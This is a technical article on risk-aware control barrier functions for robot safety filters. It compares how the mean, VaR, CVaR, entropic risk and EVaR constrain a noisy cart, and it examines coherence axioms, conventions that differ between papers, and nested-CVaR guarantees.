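# Barrier functions built on risk measures: conditional value-at-risk, entropic risk and coherent risk in safety filters

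## Barrier functions, safety filters and random disturbances

A safety filter is a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks every command, passes on the safe ones and changes the others just enough to make them safe. Many filters do this with a barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more when the robot's state counts as safe and negative when it does not. Engineers have used barrier functions on cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Probably the most striking demonstration so far was on a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen test scenarios over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the filter's limits on g-force, altitude and position. The filter held those limits in every test.

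The textbook theory assumes that the robot's model and state estimate are perfect. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, points out that this is rarely true in practice and that relying on it can give false confidence. A gust of wind, a slipping wheel or a bad position estimate makes the next state random, and therefore the next score too. The filter then needs a rule for reducing the range of possible scores to one number. It could use the mean, the probability of failure or a risk measure, which is a tool roboticists borrowed from finance that usually focuses on the worst scores.

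### States, commands and the safe set

The state, written x, is a list of numbers that suffices to predict how the robot and its surroundings will behave, typically positions and speeds. The command u is whatever the robot can set afresh at each control cycle, such as motor torques. The disturbance w covers what the model cannot predict. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, count wind, motor wear and plain modelling error under this heading. If x⁺ stands for the state one cycle later, then

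x⁺ = f(x, u, w),

where f is the model of the robot. Time runs in steps because robots compute and act in steps. The equation leaves out what happens between two steps, and a designer has to check that separately.

A barrier function h assigns each state a number, and the safe set is the set of states where h is at least zero. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor choice of h for anything with momentum, because a drone flying at a wall too fast to stop still has a positive distance. Hsu and colleagues reserve the term "safe set" for states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, and by that stricter definition the drone is already outside it. A usable h therefore has to account for stopping distance or something similar. The filter on the F-16 did this by simulating a recovery manoeuvre from the current state. The state counted as safe only if the manoeuvre would return the aircraft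 to a normal condition, such as level flight, without breaking a limit on the way.

### The condition without noise

Suppose for now that there is no disturbance, so that x⁺ = f(x, u). The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a smoothly moving system stays inside a set exactly when h is not falling at the set's edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the line from there to the modern definition, which extends the requirement from the edge to the whole safe set: h may fall, but only slowly when it is already small. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over to systems that move in steps. In the form that Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*,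 use, the condition is

h(f(x, u)) ≥ α h(x), with α between 0 and 1.

The number α is the decay factor, which some papers write as 1 − γ. Inside the safe set, the score after the next step must be at least α times the current score. With α = 0 the next state only has to be safe, and with α = 1 the score may never fall.

Induction shows that this keeps the robot safe. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set, so that h(x₀) ≥ 0, and every command satisfies the condition. After one step, h(x₁) ≥ αh(x₀). If h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏh(x₀) after k steps, then the condition gives h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ αh(xₖ), and αh(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ⁺¹h(x₀) because α is not negative. So h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏh(x₀) at every step k. Since αᵏh(x₀) is never negative, the score can shrink geometrically towards zero but cannot fall below it. The same inequality applies if the robot starts outside the safe set, where h(x₀) is negative. If α is below 1, the lower bound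 αᵏh(x₀) then rises towards zero and the score must stay at or above it, provided that suitable commands also exist outside the safe set.

The filter has to find such commands without getting in the way. Let u_nom be the command from the nominal controller, the one that does the robot's actual job and may take no account of safety. At every step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ α h(x).

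If u_nom satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter returns the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Motor limits add further constraints, so there may be no command that satisfies all the constraints.

For the usual class of continuous-time models, the safety constraint is linear in the command, so the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program (a quadratic cost under linear constraints), which standard solvers can solve in milliseconds or less. Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time the problem is in general a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve. Cosner and colleagues mention a common remedy, which is to assume that h(f(x, u)) is concave in u, so that the allowed commands form a convex set.

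A cart makes all this concrete. Let h be its distance to a wall in metres, and let u be the number of metres that it moves towards the wall in one step, so that h⁺ = h − u. (The cart stops dead after each step, so plain distance will do.) The condition reads h − u ≥ αh, or

u ≤ (1 − α)h.

With α = 0.8 and the cart 2 m from the wall, u can be at most 0.4 m. If the nominal command is always 1 m, the filter cuts it to 0.4 m, then 0.32 m, then 0.256 m, and after ten steps the cart is still 21 cm from the wall. If the nominal command is always 0.1 m, the filter does nothing until the cart is within 0.5 m of the wall. Starting from 2 m, α = 0.5 would allow a first step of 1 m, and α = 0 would let the cart reach the wall in one step.

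### When the next score is random

With the disturbance included again, the cart's next score is h⁺ = h − u + w, where w is negative when the wheels slip towards the wall. The present score h is known when the filter selects the command u, but h⁺ is a random variable, and whether h⁺ ≥ αh holds depends on a slip that has not happened yet.

One approach is to require the condition to hold for every possible disturbance. This can work if the disturbance has a known bound, and a large literature on robust control does this. It cannot work if the noise is Gaussian. For any safe set of finite size, there is some fixed chance at each step, perhaps a tiny one, that the noise moves the state further than the set is wide, whatever the command was. Over unlimited time such a jump is certain to happen, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero, and any valid guarantee must specify a finite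 number of steps.

A 2021 paper stated a theorem that a certain barrier condition keeps a noisy continuous-time system safe for ever with probability one, and several later papers relied on it. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the theorem is false with a simple counterexample. Let x be Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, with no control, and let h(x) = x. The theorem's condition becomes 0 ≥ −h(x), which is true wherever h is positive. Yet Brownian motion that starts at zero is below zero with probability one half at any later moment. The paper also gave a corrected result, in which safety with probability one can hold if the average push away from the boundary grows fast enough as h approaches zero, at least like σ²/(2h), where σ² is the variance that the noise adds to h per unit of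 time. That push grows without limit near the boundary, so no real motor can supply it.

Planning for the worst case can be useless even when a worst case exists. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Hsu and colleagues are less ready to give up on worst-case guarantees. They accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner, but worry that in driving the extreme events are also unlikely, so a statistical assessment leaves them out. That worry applies to any rule that weighs outcomes by their probability, including risk measures, but it applies less the more weight the rule puts on the tail.

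Suppose the filter does not require certainty. The cart is 1 m from the wall, with α = 0.8 and a command of 0.1 m, so without a slip the next score is 0.9 against a requirement of 0.8. The wheels slip once in a hundred steps. A slip carries the cart an extra 0.5 m on a damp floor and an extra 4 m on an icy one. A negative score measures how far past the wall the cart would have gone if the wall had not been there, which is a crude proxy for how hard it hits.

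| | Damp floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next score without a slip (99%) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Next score with a slip (1%) | 0.4 | −3.1 |
| Mean of the next score | 0.895 | 0.86 |
| Probability that the score is at least 0.8 | 99% | 99% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both floors satisfy a condition on the mean, E[h⁺] ≥ αh, because one crash in a hundred steps barely moves the average. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020) argue in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* that safety in the mean makes sense only for someone who cares about a large number of runs taken together. A passenger in a car cares about that one run. Still, Cosner and colleagues prove that if h can never exceed some value M, a controller that meets the mean condition everywhere leaves the safe set within K steps with probability at most 1 − (h(x₀)/M)αᴷ. This bound can be very weak. Even from the best possible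 starting score, it reaches 89% after ten steps with α = 0.8. Keeping it below 10% over a hundred steps requires an α of about 0.999, which hardly lets the average score fall at all.

The other common substitute is a chance constraint, which requires h⁺ ≥ αh with probability at least 1 − δ. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. This guarantee weakens as H grows. Over a hundred steps, a δ of 1% guarantees a probability of only about 37%, and guaranteeing 99% requires a δ of about one in ten thousand.

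The two floors show a different weakness of the chance constraint, which limits how often misses occur but not how large they are. Both floors satisfy it at 99%, although a slip on the damp floor leaves the cart 40 cm clear of the wall and a slip on the icy floor sends it into the wall. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Ranking the controllers by the lowest cost that each exceeds at most 30% of the time favors the second, at 1.99 against 2.

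Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes does distinguish the floors, since the damp floor just passes and the icy floor fails badly. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at a risk level of 5%.

Whether a risk measure improves on a chance constraint depends on h. If every collision is equally bad, it doesn't matter how negative h becomes, and Majumdar and Pavone themselves acknowledge that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. Replacing h with h³ also changes the tail average, even though it doesn't change the safe set or the probability of leaving it. A designer who applies a risk measure to h must therefore justify the units of h, which a chance constraint at zero doesn't require. Mestres and colleagues add that CVaR controllers can be quite conservative and are tractable only for a small class of robots and constraints.

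### From finance to barrier functions

Banks faced the quantile problem first. In the 1990s they mainly measured risk with value-at-risk, a quantile of the distribution of gains and losses. In a talk called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath objected that using value-at-risk can discourage diversification. His paper of the same title, written with three co-authors (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, including that it should never penalize diversification, and called measures with all four "coherent". CVaR is coherent, unlike value-at-risk. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

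Majumdar and Pavone applied the argument to robotics. They imagined a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover whatever damage the robot may do, and asked which rules for setting the deposit would be sensible. They proposed that a rule should have the four properties of coherence plus two more, and CVaR satisfies all six. They were mainly calling for a standard rather than presenting a method, and their work did not involve barrier functions.

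Ahmadi and colleagues made that connection in 2020 by requiring the CVaR of the next score, instead of the score itself, to be at least αh(x). In their case study, a robot walking among obstacles left the safe region both without a barrier and with a barrier on the mean, but stayed inside with the CVaR barrier. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) extended the construction to any coherent risk measure, under the name "risk control barrier functions", and tested it on a simulated cart-pole. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) applies CVaR barriers to road vehicles, and *DiffCVaR* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning.

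The vocabulary has not settled, so readers have to check the formula behind each name. Black, Fainekos and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Under Uncertainty*, call their barrier "risk-aware", but by risk they mean the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given time, regardless of how far it leaves. Under the classification in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), this approach is risk-neutral, because a probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The method is still useful for bounding that probability. In a simulation of 100,000 runs, an older barrier of the same family guaranteed a failure rate of at most 50.5% and produced no failures. With the barrier of Black and colleagues, set to the same 50.5%, 45.8% of the runs failed, so its bound was close to the observed failure rate.

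## Choosing a risk measure

With a risk measure ρ, the barrier condition is ρ(h⁺) ≥ αh, where ρ(h⁺) is the fixed score that the filter treats as equally good as the random next score h⁺. The usual candidates are the mean, value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk, entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk. In the example below, the largest permitted step ranges from 96 cm down to 13 cm, depending on the measure.

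### Five measures on a noisy cart

Put the cart 2 m from the wall with α = 0.5, so that the next score must be worth at least 1. The wheels can now slip by two different amounts:

h⁺ = h − u + w, where w is 0, −0.2 or −1 metre with probability 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

Only w is random when the filter acts. All five measures let known amounts move outside, so ρ(h − u + w) = h − u + ρ(w), and the largest permitted step is

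u = (1 − α)h + ρ(w) = 1 + ρ(w).

A negative u means that the cart has to back away from the wall.

The mean of w is 0.08 × (−0.2) + 0.02 × (−1) = −0.036, which permits a step of 0.964 m.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at risk level β is the value that marks off the worst share β of outcomes:

VaR_β(X) = sup{ζ : P(X ≤ ζ) ≤ β}.

With β = 0.05, the 5% mark falls among the 0.2 m slips, because the 1 m slips fill the worst 2% and the 0.2 m slips fill the next 8%. VaR is therefore −0.2 m, and the cart may move 0.8 m. The constraint VaR_β(h⁺) ≥ αh is equivalent to a chance constraint, which requires h⁺ ≥ αh with probability at least 1 − β.

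Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages VaR over all the levels from 0 to β:

CVaR_β(X) = (1/β) ∫₀^β VaR_s(X) ds.

On the cart this gives (0.02 × (−1) + 0.03 × (−0.2)) / 0.05 = −0.52, which permits a step of 0.48 m. The average counts only three of the eight percentage points of probability on the 0.2 m slips. A popular shortcut, the mean of X given that X ≤ VaR_β(X), counts all eight, so it gives −0.36 and permits 0.64 m. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that the shortcut needs a distribution function that is continuous at the VaR, and the cart's is not. Singletary and colleagues print the shortcut in a paper that assumes finitely many disturbance values, a setting where it can fail, but the optimization formula they go on to use is correct. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes a repair by Rockafellar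 and Uryasev, which takes a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the outcomes strictly beyond it. For the cart, this is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.52 again.

Entropic risk weights bad outcomes exponentially:

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], with θ > 0 and log the natural logarithm.

For small θ, the entropic risk is roughly the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, and as θ grows it approaches the worst outcome. With θ = 2, the expectation on the cart is 0.9 + 0.119 + 0.148 = 1.167, which gives an entropic risk of −0.077 and a permitted step of 0.923 m.

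Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) uses the same exponentials but takes a risk level β instead of θ. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from Chernoff's inequality, which for any threshold ℓ and any θ > 0 gives

P(X ≤ ℓ) ≤ exp(θℓ) E[exp(−θX)].

Set the right-hand side equal to β and solve for ℓ. The result is the entropic risk plus (log β)/θ, a negative correction. At most a share β of outcomes lies at or below this ℓ, so ℓ cannot exceed the VaR. Every θ yields such a bound, and EVaR is the best of them:

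EVaR_β(X) = sup over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)] + (log β)/θ }.

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) and showed that it also bounds CVaR. On the cart, the best θ is about 5.9, EVaR is −0.87, and the step shrinks to 0.13 m. Optimizing EVaR amounts to optimizing entropic risk for a particular θ, which depends on β (*Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization*, 2022).

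Now let the rare slip be 3 m long instead of 1 m, with the same 2% probability.

| Measure | Largest step, rare slip of 1 m | Largest step, rare slip of 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.964 | 0.924 |
| VaR, β = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 2 | 0.923 | −0.10 |
| EVaR, β = 0.05 | 0.13 | −1.60 |

VaR permits the same step as before, and would even if the slip were 300 m. The mean shortens the step by 4 cm, while CVaR makes the cart retreat by 32 cm. Entropic risk is nearly as permissive as the mean for the 1 m slip but much closer to CVaR for the 3 m slip, because the exponential weights the two slips by about 7 and 403.

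VaR also jumps as the risk level β changes, whereas CVaR varies continuously. With the 1 m slip, VaR permits a metre if β is 10% or more, 0.8 m between 2% and 10%, and nothing below 2%. A designer who picks β = 2% therefore needs to know the slip probability very precisely.

### The four axioms

Artzner and colleagues wrote their four properties for financial positions. For a score where higher is safer, they read as follows.

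- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A command that does at least as well whatever the disturbance must not get a lower rating.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c. One certain extra metre of clearance is worth one metre.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0. Doubling every outcome doubles the rating.
- Credit for diversification: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two risks together are no worse than the two rated separately and added.

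CVaR, EVaR, the mean and the worst possible outcome all meet the four coherence axioms. Since the mean is among them, coherence alone does not make a measure cautious.

VaR fails the last axiom. Suppose two wheels each slip independently with probability 4%, and each slip loses the cart 1 m. At β = 0.05 each wheel's VaR is 0, because 4% is less than 5%. But at least one wheel slips with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the total is −1. An engineer who set a margin for each wheel from its VaR and added them up would leave no margin, although the VaR of the total requires 1 m. Adding CVaRs is conservative: each wheel's CVaR is −0.8, so the sum is −1.6, while the CVaR of the total is only −1.03. *A Risk-Aware Control* (Kishida, 2023) uses this property to bound the risk of a weighted sum of disturbances by adding up the risks of its components.

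Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. In an example from *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), translated to scores, a quantity is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its entropic value at θ = 1 is 0.380. Doubling the quantity raises the value to 0.566 rather than 0.760. For a robot, θ therefore has units, and the cart's θ of 2 was per metre. If a programmer switches h to centimetres and leaves θ at 2, the permitted step for the 1 m slip drops from 92 cm to about 2 cm, because the filter behaves almost as if the worst slip were certain.

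The same example breaks the diversification axiom as written, because doubling a quantity is adding it to itself. Entropic risk does satisfy a weaker version that concerns mixtures:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1.

Föllmer and Schied proposed a class of measures that keeps this property and drops positive homogeneity. Finance papers, which usually measure losses, call the property convexity, and *On E-Backtesting* (2026) gives entropic risk as an important example of a convex measure that is not coherent. Dropping homogeneity may be reasonable for a robot. A collision at twice the speed carries four times the energy, so a designer might well want the penalty to grow faster than the overshoot.

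### The worst mean over a set of distributions

Coherent measures have a second description, which is probably more useful to an engineer than the axioms. Let P be the distribution in the robot's model. Subject to a technical continuity condition, every coherent measure has the form

ρ(X) = the lowest value of E_Q[X] over all Q in some set 𝒬,

where each Q gives new probabilities to the same outcomes. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, derives this from convex duality. For the mean, 𝒬 contains only P. For the worst outcome, it contains every possible reweighting.

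The set for CVaR contains the distributions in which no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/β. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities pⱼ, Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022), in *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures*, write this as a cap on each new probability, qⱼ ≤ pⱼ/β in the notation used here. On the cart with β = 0.05, the probability of the 1 m slip can rise from 2% to at most 40%. The cap for the 0.2 m slip is 160%, so in the worst case it takes the remaining 60%, leaving nothing for steps without a slip. The mean is then 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.52, the CVaR found earlier. The 0.48 m step therefore satisfies the condition on the mean even if the long slip is twenty times as common as the model assumes.

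For EVaR the limit applies to the relative entropy, a measure of how far Q departs from P overall:

Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ −log β.

At β = 0.05 the limit is about 3.0. The worst distribution within it puts 86% of the weight on the 1 m slip, 3% on the 0.2 m slip and 11% on no slip. EVaR can put much more weight on a single rare outcome than CVaR, which explains the 13 cm step.

This view also shows why EVaR is never above CVaR. The relative entropy is the average of log(qⱼ/pⱼ) under Q. If no ratio qⱼ/pⱼ exceeds 1/β, that average cannot exceed log(1/β) = −log β. CVaR's set therefore lies inside EVaR's, so the lowest mean over EVaR's set is no higher than the lowest mean over CVaR's. Delbaen's *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) derives the ordering from the same inclusion. CVaR is never above VaR because it averages VaR over levels at least as cautious, so EVaR_β ≤ CVaR_β ≤ VaR_β.

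Entropic risk has a similar form but uses a penalty instead of a limit. It is the minimum, over all Q, of E_Q[X] plus 1/θ times the relative entropy. Other limits give other risk measures, and Dixit and colleagues also consider a limit on total variation, the amount of probability moved from some outcomes to others. If 5% may move, the worst Q for the cart raises the probability of a 1 m slip from 2% to 7%, and the permitted step is 0.914 m. This limit might suit someone who thinks the model's probabilities could be off by a few percentage points but not by a factor of twenty.

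None of these sets helps with an outcome that the model leaves out. Every Q must assign probability zero to any outcome that has probability zero under P, so if the model omits icy patches, no choice of β will account for them.

Kusuoka proved that, under mild conditions, any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes equals the lowest of some set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. EVaR can be written this way, although Delbaen found no simple formula for the weights.

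### Gaussian scores

If the next score is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, all five measures have short formulas. In these formulas, φ is the standard normal density and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β. The three columns on the right show how many standard deviations each measure subtracts from the mean.

| Measure | Formula | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 |
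|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR | μ − zσ | 1.645 | 2.326 | 3.719 |
| CVaR | μ − σφ(z)/β | 2.063 | 2.665 | 3.958 |
| EVaR | μ − σ√(−2 log β) | 2.448 | 3.035 | 4.292 |
| Entropic risk | μ − θσ²/2 | θσ/2 | θσ/2 | θσ/2 |

The EVaR formula follows from the entropic risk formula. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gives the proof for losses. For scores, EVaR is the maximum of μ − θσ²/2 + (log β)/θ over θ > 0. The maximum occurs at θ = √(−2 log β)/σ, and substituting this value gives the formula in the table.

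With Gaussian scores, VaR, CVaR and EVaR differ only in the multiplier on σ. CVaR at 5% equals VaR at about 2%, and EVaR at 5% equals VaR at about 0.7%. Shaw (2011), in *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations*, writes of the "impotence" of switching from VaR to CVaR while keeping a Gaussian model. A filter designer who assumes Gaussian scores and replaces a chance constraint with CVaR is in effect choosing a smaller δ. Entropic risk is a little different because its multiplier grows with σ, so it penalizes a wide spread more than proportionally.

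The differences between risk measures reappear when the distribution has heavy tails. Shaw compares a Gaussian with a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. At the 2.5% level, VaR is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean for both distributions, but CVaR is 2.34 for the Gaussian and 2.82 for the Student t. At the 0.01% level, VaR increases from 3.72 for the Gaussian to 9.22 for the Student t, and CVaR increases from 3.96 to 12.3.

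Entropic risk and EVaR are unusable with the Student t distribution. Its tail shrinks too slowly for E[exp(−θX)] to be finite, so both measures equal minus infinity and the filter rejects every command. Entropic risk can be minus infinity even with Gaussian noise. If h is a constant minus the square of a Gaussian position error with standard deviation σ, the expectation is infinite once θ reaches 1/(2σ²). Chapman and colleagues mention a well-known related problem in linear control with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where too cautious a setting causes what the literature calls "neurotic breakdown".

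### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers differ in which tail they treat as bad and how they write its size, so anyone copying a formula from one paper into another's code has to check both. Singletary and colleagues and *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) use scores and write the size of the lower tail as β. Akella and colleagues also use β for the tail, but their variable is a cost, so the upper tail is the bad one. *RASR* (2022), which covers planning with rewards, uses the lower tail and writes its size as 1 − β.

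| Work | Variable | Bad tail | Setting for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues | score | lower | β = 0.05 |
| Akella and colleagues | cost | upper | β = 0.05 |
| Chapman and colleagues | cost | upper | α = 0.05 |
| Dixit and colleagues | cost | upper | α = 0.95 |
| *RASR* | reward | lower | β = 0.95 |

Confusing β with 1 − β makes the filter less cautious without causing an error message. When CVaR is computed over the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, the cart can move 0.962 m instead of 0.48 m, which is practically the same distance as under the mean. The same mistake appears in published work. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) defines EVaR with an entropy limit of −log(1 − α), where 1 − α is the tail, but uses −log α in the optimization problem. At α = 0.95, this lowers the limit from 3.0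 to 0.05, and the cart's step under EVaR would grow from 0.13 m to 0.90 m.

Confusing the tails is just as easy to miss. A cost formula is converted to a score formula by substituting −h for the cost and changing the sign of the result. Kishida warns that CVaR[−h⁺] ≤ −αh is not the same condition as CVaR[h⁺] ≥ αh. This is true if CVaR means the upper-tail average in both, because the second condition then averages the best outcomes and would let the cart take a full metre. If the second CVaR is a lower-tail average, as it is for Singletary and colleagues, the two conditions agree whenever the distribution is known.

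The inequality in the mixture axiom also has to flip. A risk measure of cost is convex, so the corresponding measure of a score is concave, with ≥ where the cost version has ≤. Singletary and colleagues list the axiom for scores as "convexity" and print it with ≤. This cannot hold for CVaR, because in the two-wheel example an equal mixture of the two slips has a CVaR of −0.52, which is above the average of the separate values, −0.8. The error doesn't affect their safety proof when the decay factor is constant, because the proof then uses only monotonicity and positive homogeneity.

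### When each measure suits

VaR, like any chance constraint, suits failures that are all equally bad. CVaR fits better when the size of a violation matters and h has natural units. In the stormwater system that Chapman and colleagues use as an example, h can be measured in metres, and water that rises a metre too high is worse than water that rises a centimetre too high. Since CVaR is never above VaR, a filter that meets the CVaR condition at level β also meets the chance constraint at that level.

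The mean is the obvious baseline for judging whether a more conservative risk measure makes any difference, even where the mean is too lax to use in the filter.

The choice between CVaR and the two exponential measures may depend on computation. CVaR is hard to compute even for a sum of independent random variables, as Dixit and colleagues note in their paper on EVaR, so engineers usually have to approximate it by sampling. Exponential measures are easier to compute for such sums because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and with independent disturbances the expectation of that product is the product of the expectations. According to Ahmadi-Javid's abstract, a broad class of optimization problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with EVaR. The tails of the disturbances must be light enough for the exponentials to have finite expectations, which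 rules out EVaR for some noise models where CVaR works.

Of the two exponential measures, EVaR has the parameter that is easier to interpret, since β has the same meaning in any units. Entropic risk is simpler because it needs no search over θ, and, unlike EVaR, it ranks plans consistently from one time step to the next. *RASR* compares several measures on three properties: whether they depend only on the distribution of outcomes, whether they have this consistency over time, and whether they are positively homogeneous. Only the mean and the worst case have all three. Entropic risk lacks homogeneity, while CVaR and EVaR lack consistency over time.

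The same β gives different levels of caution under different measures. On the cart with the 1 m slip, EVaR would need a β of about 0.27 to permit the same 0.48 m step as CVaR at 0.05, and the matching β would change with different noise. If one measure proves more conservative than another in an experiment that uses the same β for both, the result may therefore reflect only the ordering EVaR ≤ CVaR ≤ VaR. A fairer comparison would tune each filter to the same failure rate and then compare how much each interferes with the robot's task.

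## Writing the CVaR barrier condition and what it guarantees over time

Ahmadi and colleagues call h a CVaR barrier function if, for some α between 0 and 1, CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) at every state x. They prove that a robot that meets this condition at every step is safe, and Singletary and colleagues prove the same with any coherent risk measure ρ in place of CVaR. Both groups define safety by nesting the risk measure, with one application per step. A robot can be safe in this sense and still leave the safe set in most of its runs, which most readers would not expect from the term "CVaR-safe".

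### The proof, axiom by axiom

Let ρ₀ be the risk measure applied before the first step, when only x₀ is known, and let ρ₁ be the same measure applied after the first step, when x₁ is known too. The condition then gives two inequalities:

ρ₀(h(x₁)) ≥ αh(x₀),

ρ₁(h(x₂)) ≥ αh(x₁), for every x₁ that might occur.

Before the first step, both sides of the second inequality are random, because x₁ is. The left side is at least as large as the right in every outcome, so monotonicity gives

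ρ₀(ρ₁(h(x₂))) ≥ ρ₀(αh(x₁)).

Positive homogeneity then moves α outside the measure, and the first inequality does the rest:

ρ₀(αh(x₁)) = αρ₀(h(x₁)) ≥ α²h(x₀).

Every further step adds one layer of ρ and one factor of α. With ρᵗ standing for t layers, the theorem is

ρᵗ(h(x_t)) ≥ αᵗh(x₀),

and the right-hand side is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set. The proof uses no other axiom. VaR is monotone and positively homogeneous too, so a chance constraint goes through the same argument. A slip can carry the robot out of the safe set, and the induction continues from there, so the filter must be able to find suitable commands at unsafe states as well.

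Singletary and colleagues also let the decay depend on the score. They replace αh with a(h), where a is an increasing convex function with a(0) = 0 and a(h) < h for positive h. The proof then requires ρ(a(X)) ≥ a(ρ(X)) in place of positive homogeneity. This inequality holds because ρ(X) can be written as the lowest mean of X over a set of distributions Q. For each Q, Jensen's inequality gives E_Q[a(X)] ≥ a(E_Q[X]), and a(E_Q[X]) ≥ a(ρ(X)) because E_Q[X] ≥ ρ(X) and a is increasing. The lowest of the means E_Q[a(X)], which is ρ(a(X)), is therefore at least a(ρ(X)).

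An example is a(h) = max(h/2, h − 1). Within 2 m of the wall, the cart may lose up to half its distance to the wall in one step. Farther out, it may lose at most 1 m per step, which works as a speed limit. Convexity rules out designs that let the robot lose a larger share of its score far from the boundary than close to it.

### What nested CVaR measures

Ahmadi and colleagues use CVaRᵗ_β(h(x_t)) to denote nested CVaR, which takes the CVaR of a CVaR repeatedly, with one layer for each step. The notation is easy to misread as the CVaR of the score at time t, which can even have the opposite sign from the nested value.

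Suppose the cart starts 2 m from the wall, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, and drives along the wall over two patches of floor. On the first patch, it keeps its distance with probability 95% and slides to 1 m with probability 5%. If it is at 2 m when it reaches the second patch, it slips 5 m towards the wall with probability 1%. If it is at 1 m, the floor is dry and it moves to exactly 0.5 m.

| First step | Second step | Probability | h(x₂) |
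|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 m | No slip | 94.05% | 2 |
| Stays at 2 m | Slips 5 m | 0.95% | −3 |
| Slides to 1 m | Moves to 0.5 m | 5% | 0.5 |

The cart meets the barrier condition everywhere on this tree. The CVaR of h(x₁) is 1, which is half of 2. From 2 m, the worst 5% of second steps average (0.01 × (−3) + 0.04 × 2)/0.05 = 1, again half of 2. From 1 m, the next score is 0.5, which is half of 1.

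To get the nested CVaR, work backwards. After the first step the second is worth either 1 or 0.5, and the worst 5% of first steps all lead to 0.5. The nested CVaR is therefore 0.5, exactly the α²h(x₀) that the theorem promises. The plain CVaR of h(x₂) is the average over the worst 5% of complete runs:

(0.0095 × (−3) + 0.0405 × 0.5)/0.05 = −0.165.

So the filter meets every condition of the theorem, but the average of the worst 5% of final positions is still past the wall. This happens because plain CVaR and nested CVaR reweight probabilities differently. Under plain CVaR, the reweighting can make the 5 m slip certain once the cart has stayed at 2 m, which multiplies the slip's conditional probability by 100. Nested CVaR caps this factor at 1/β = 20 in each step.

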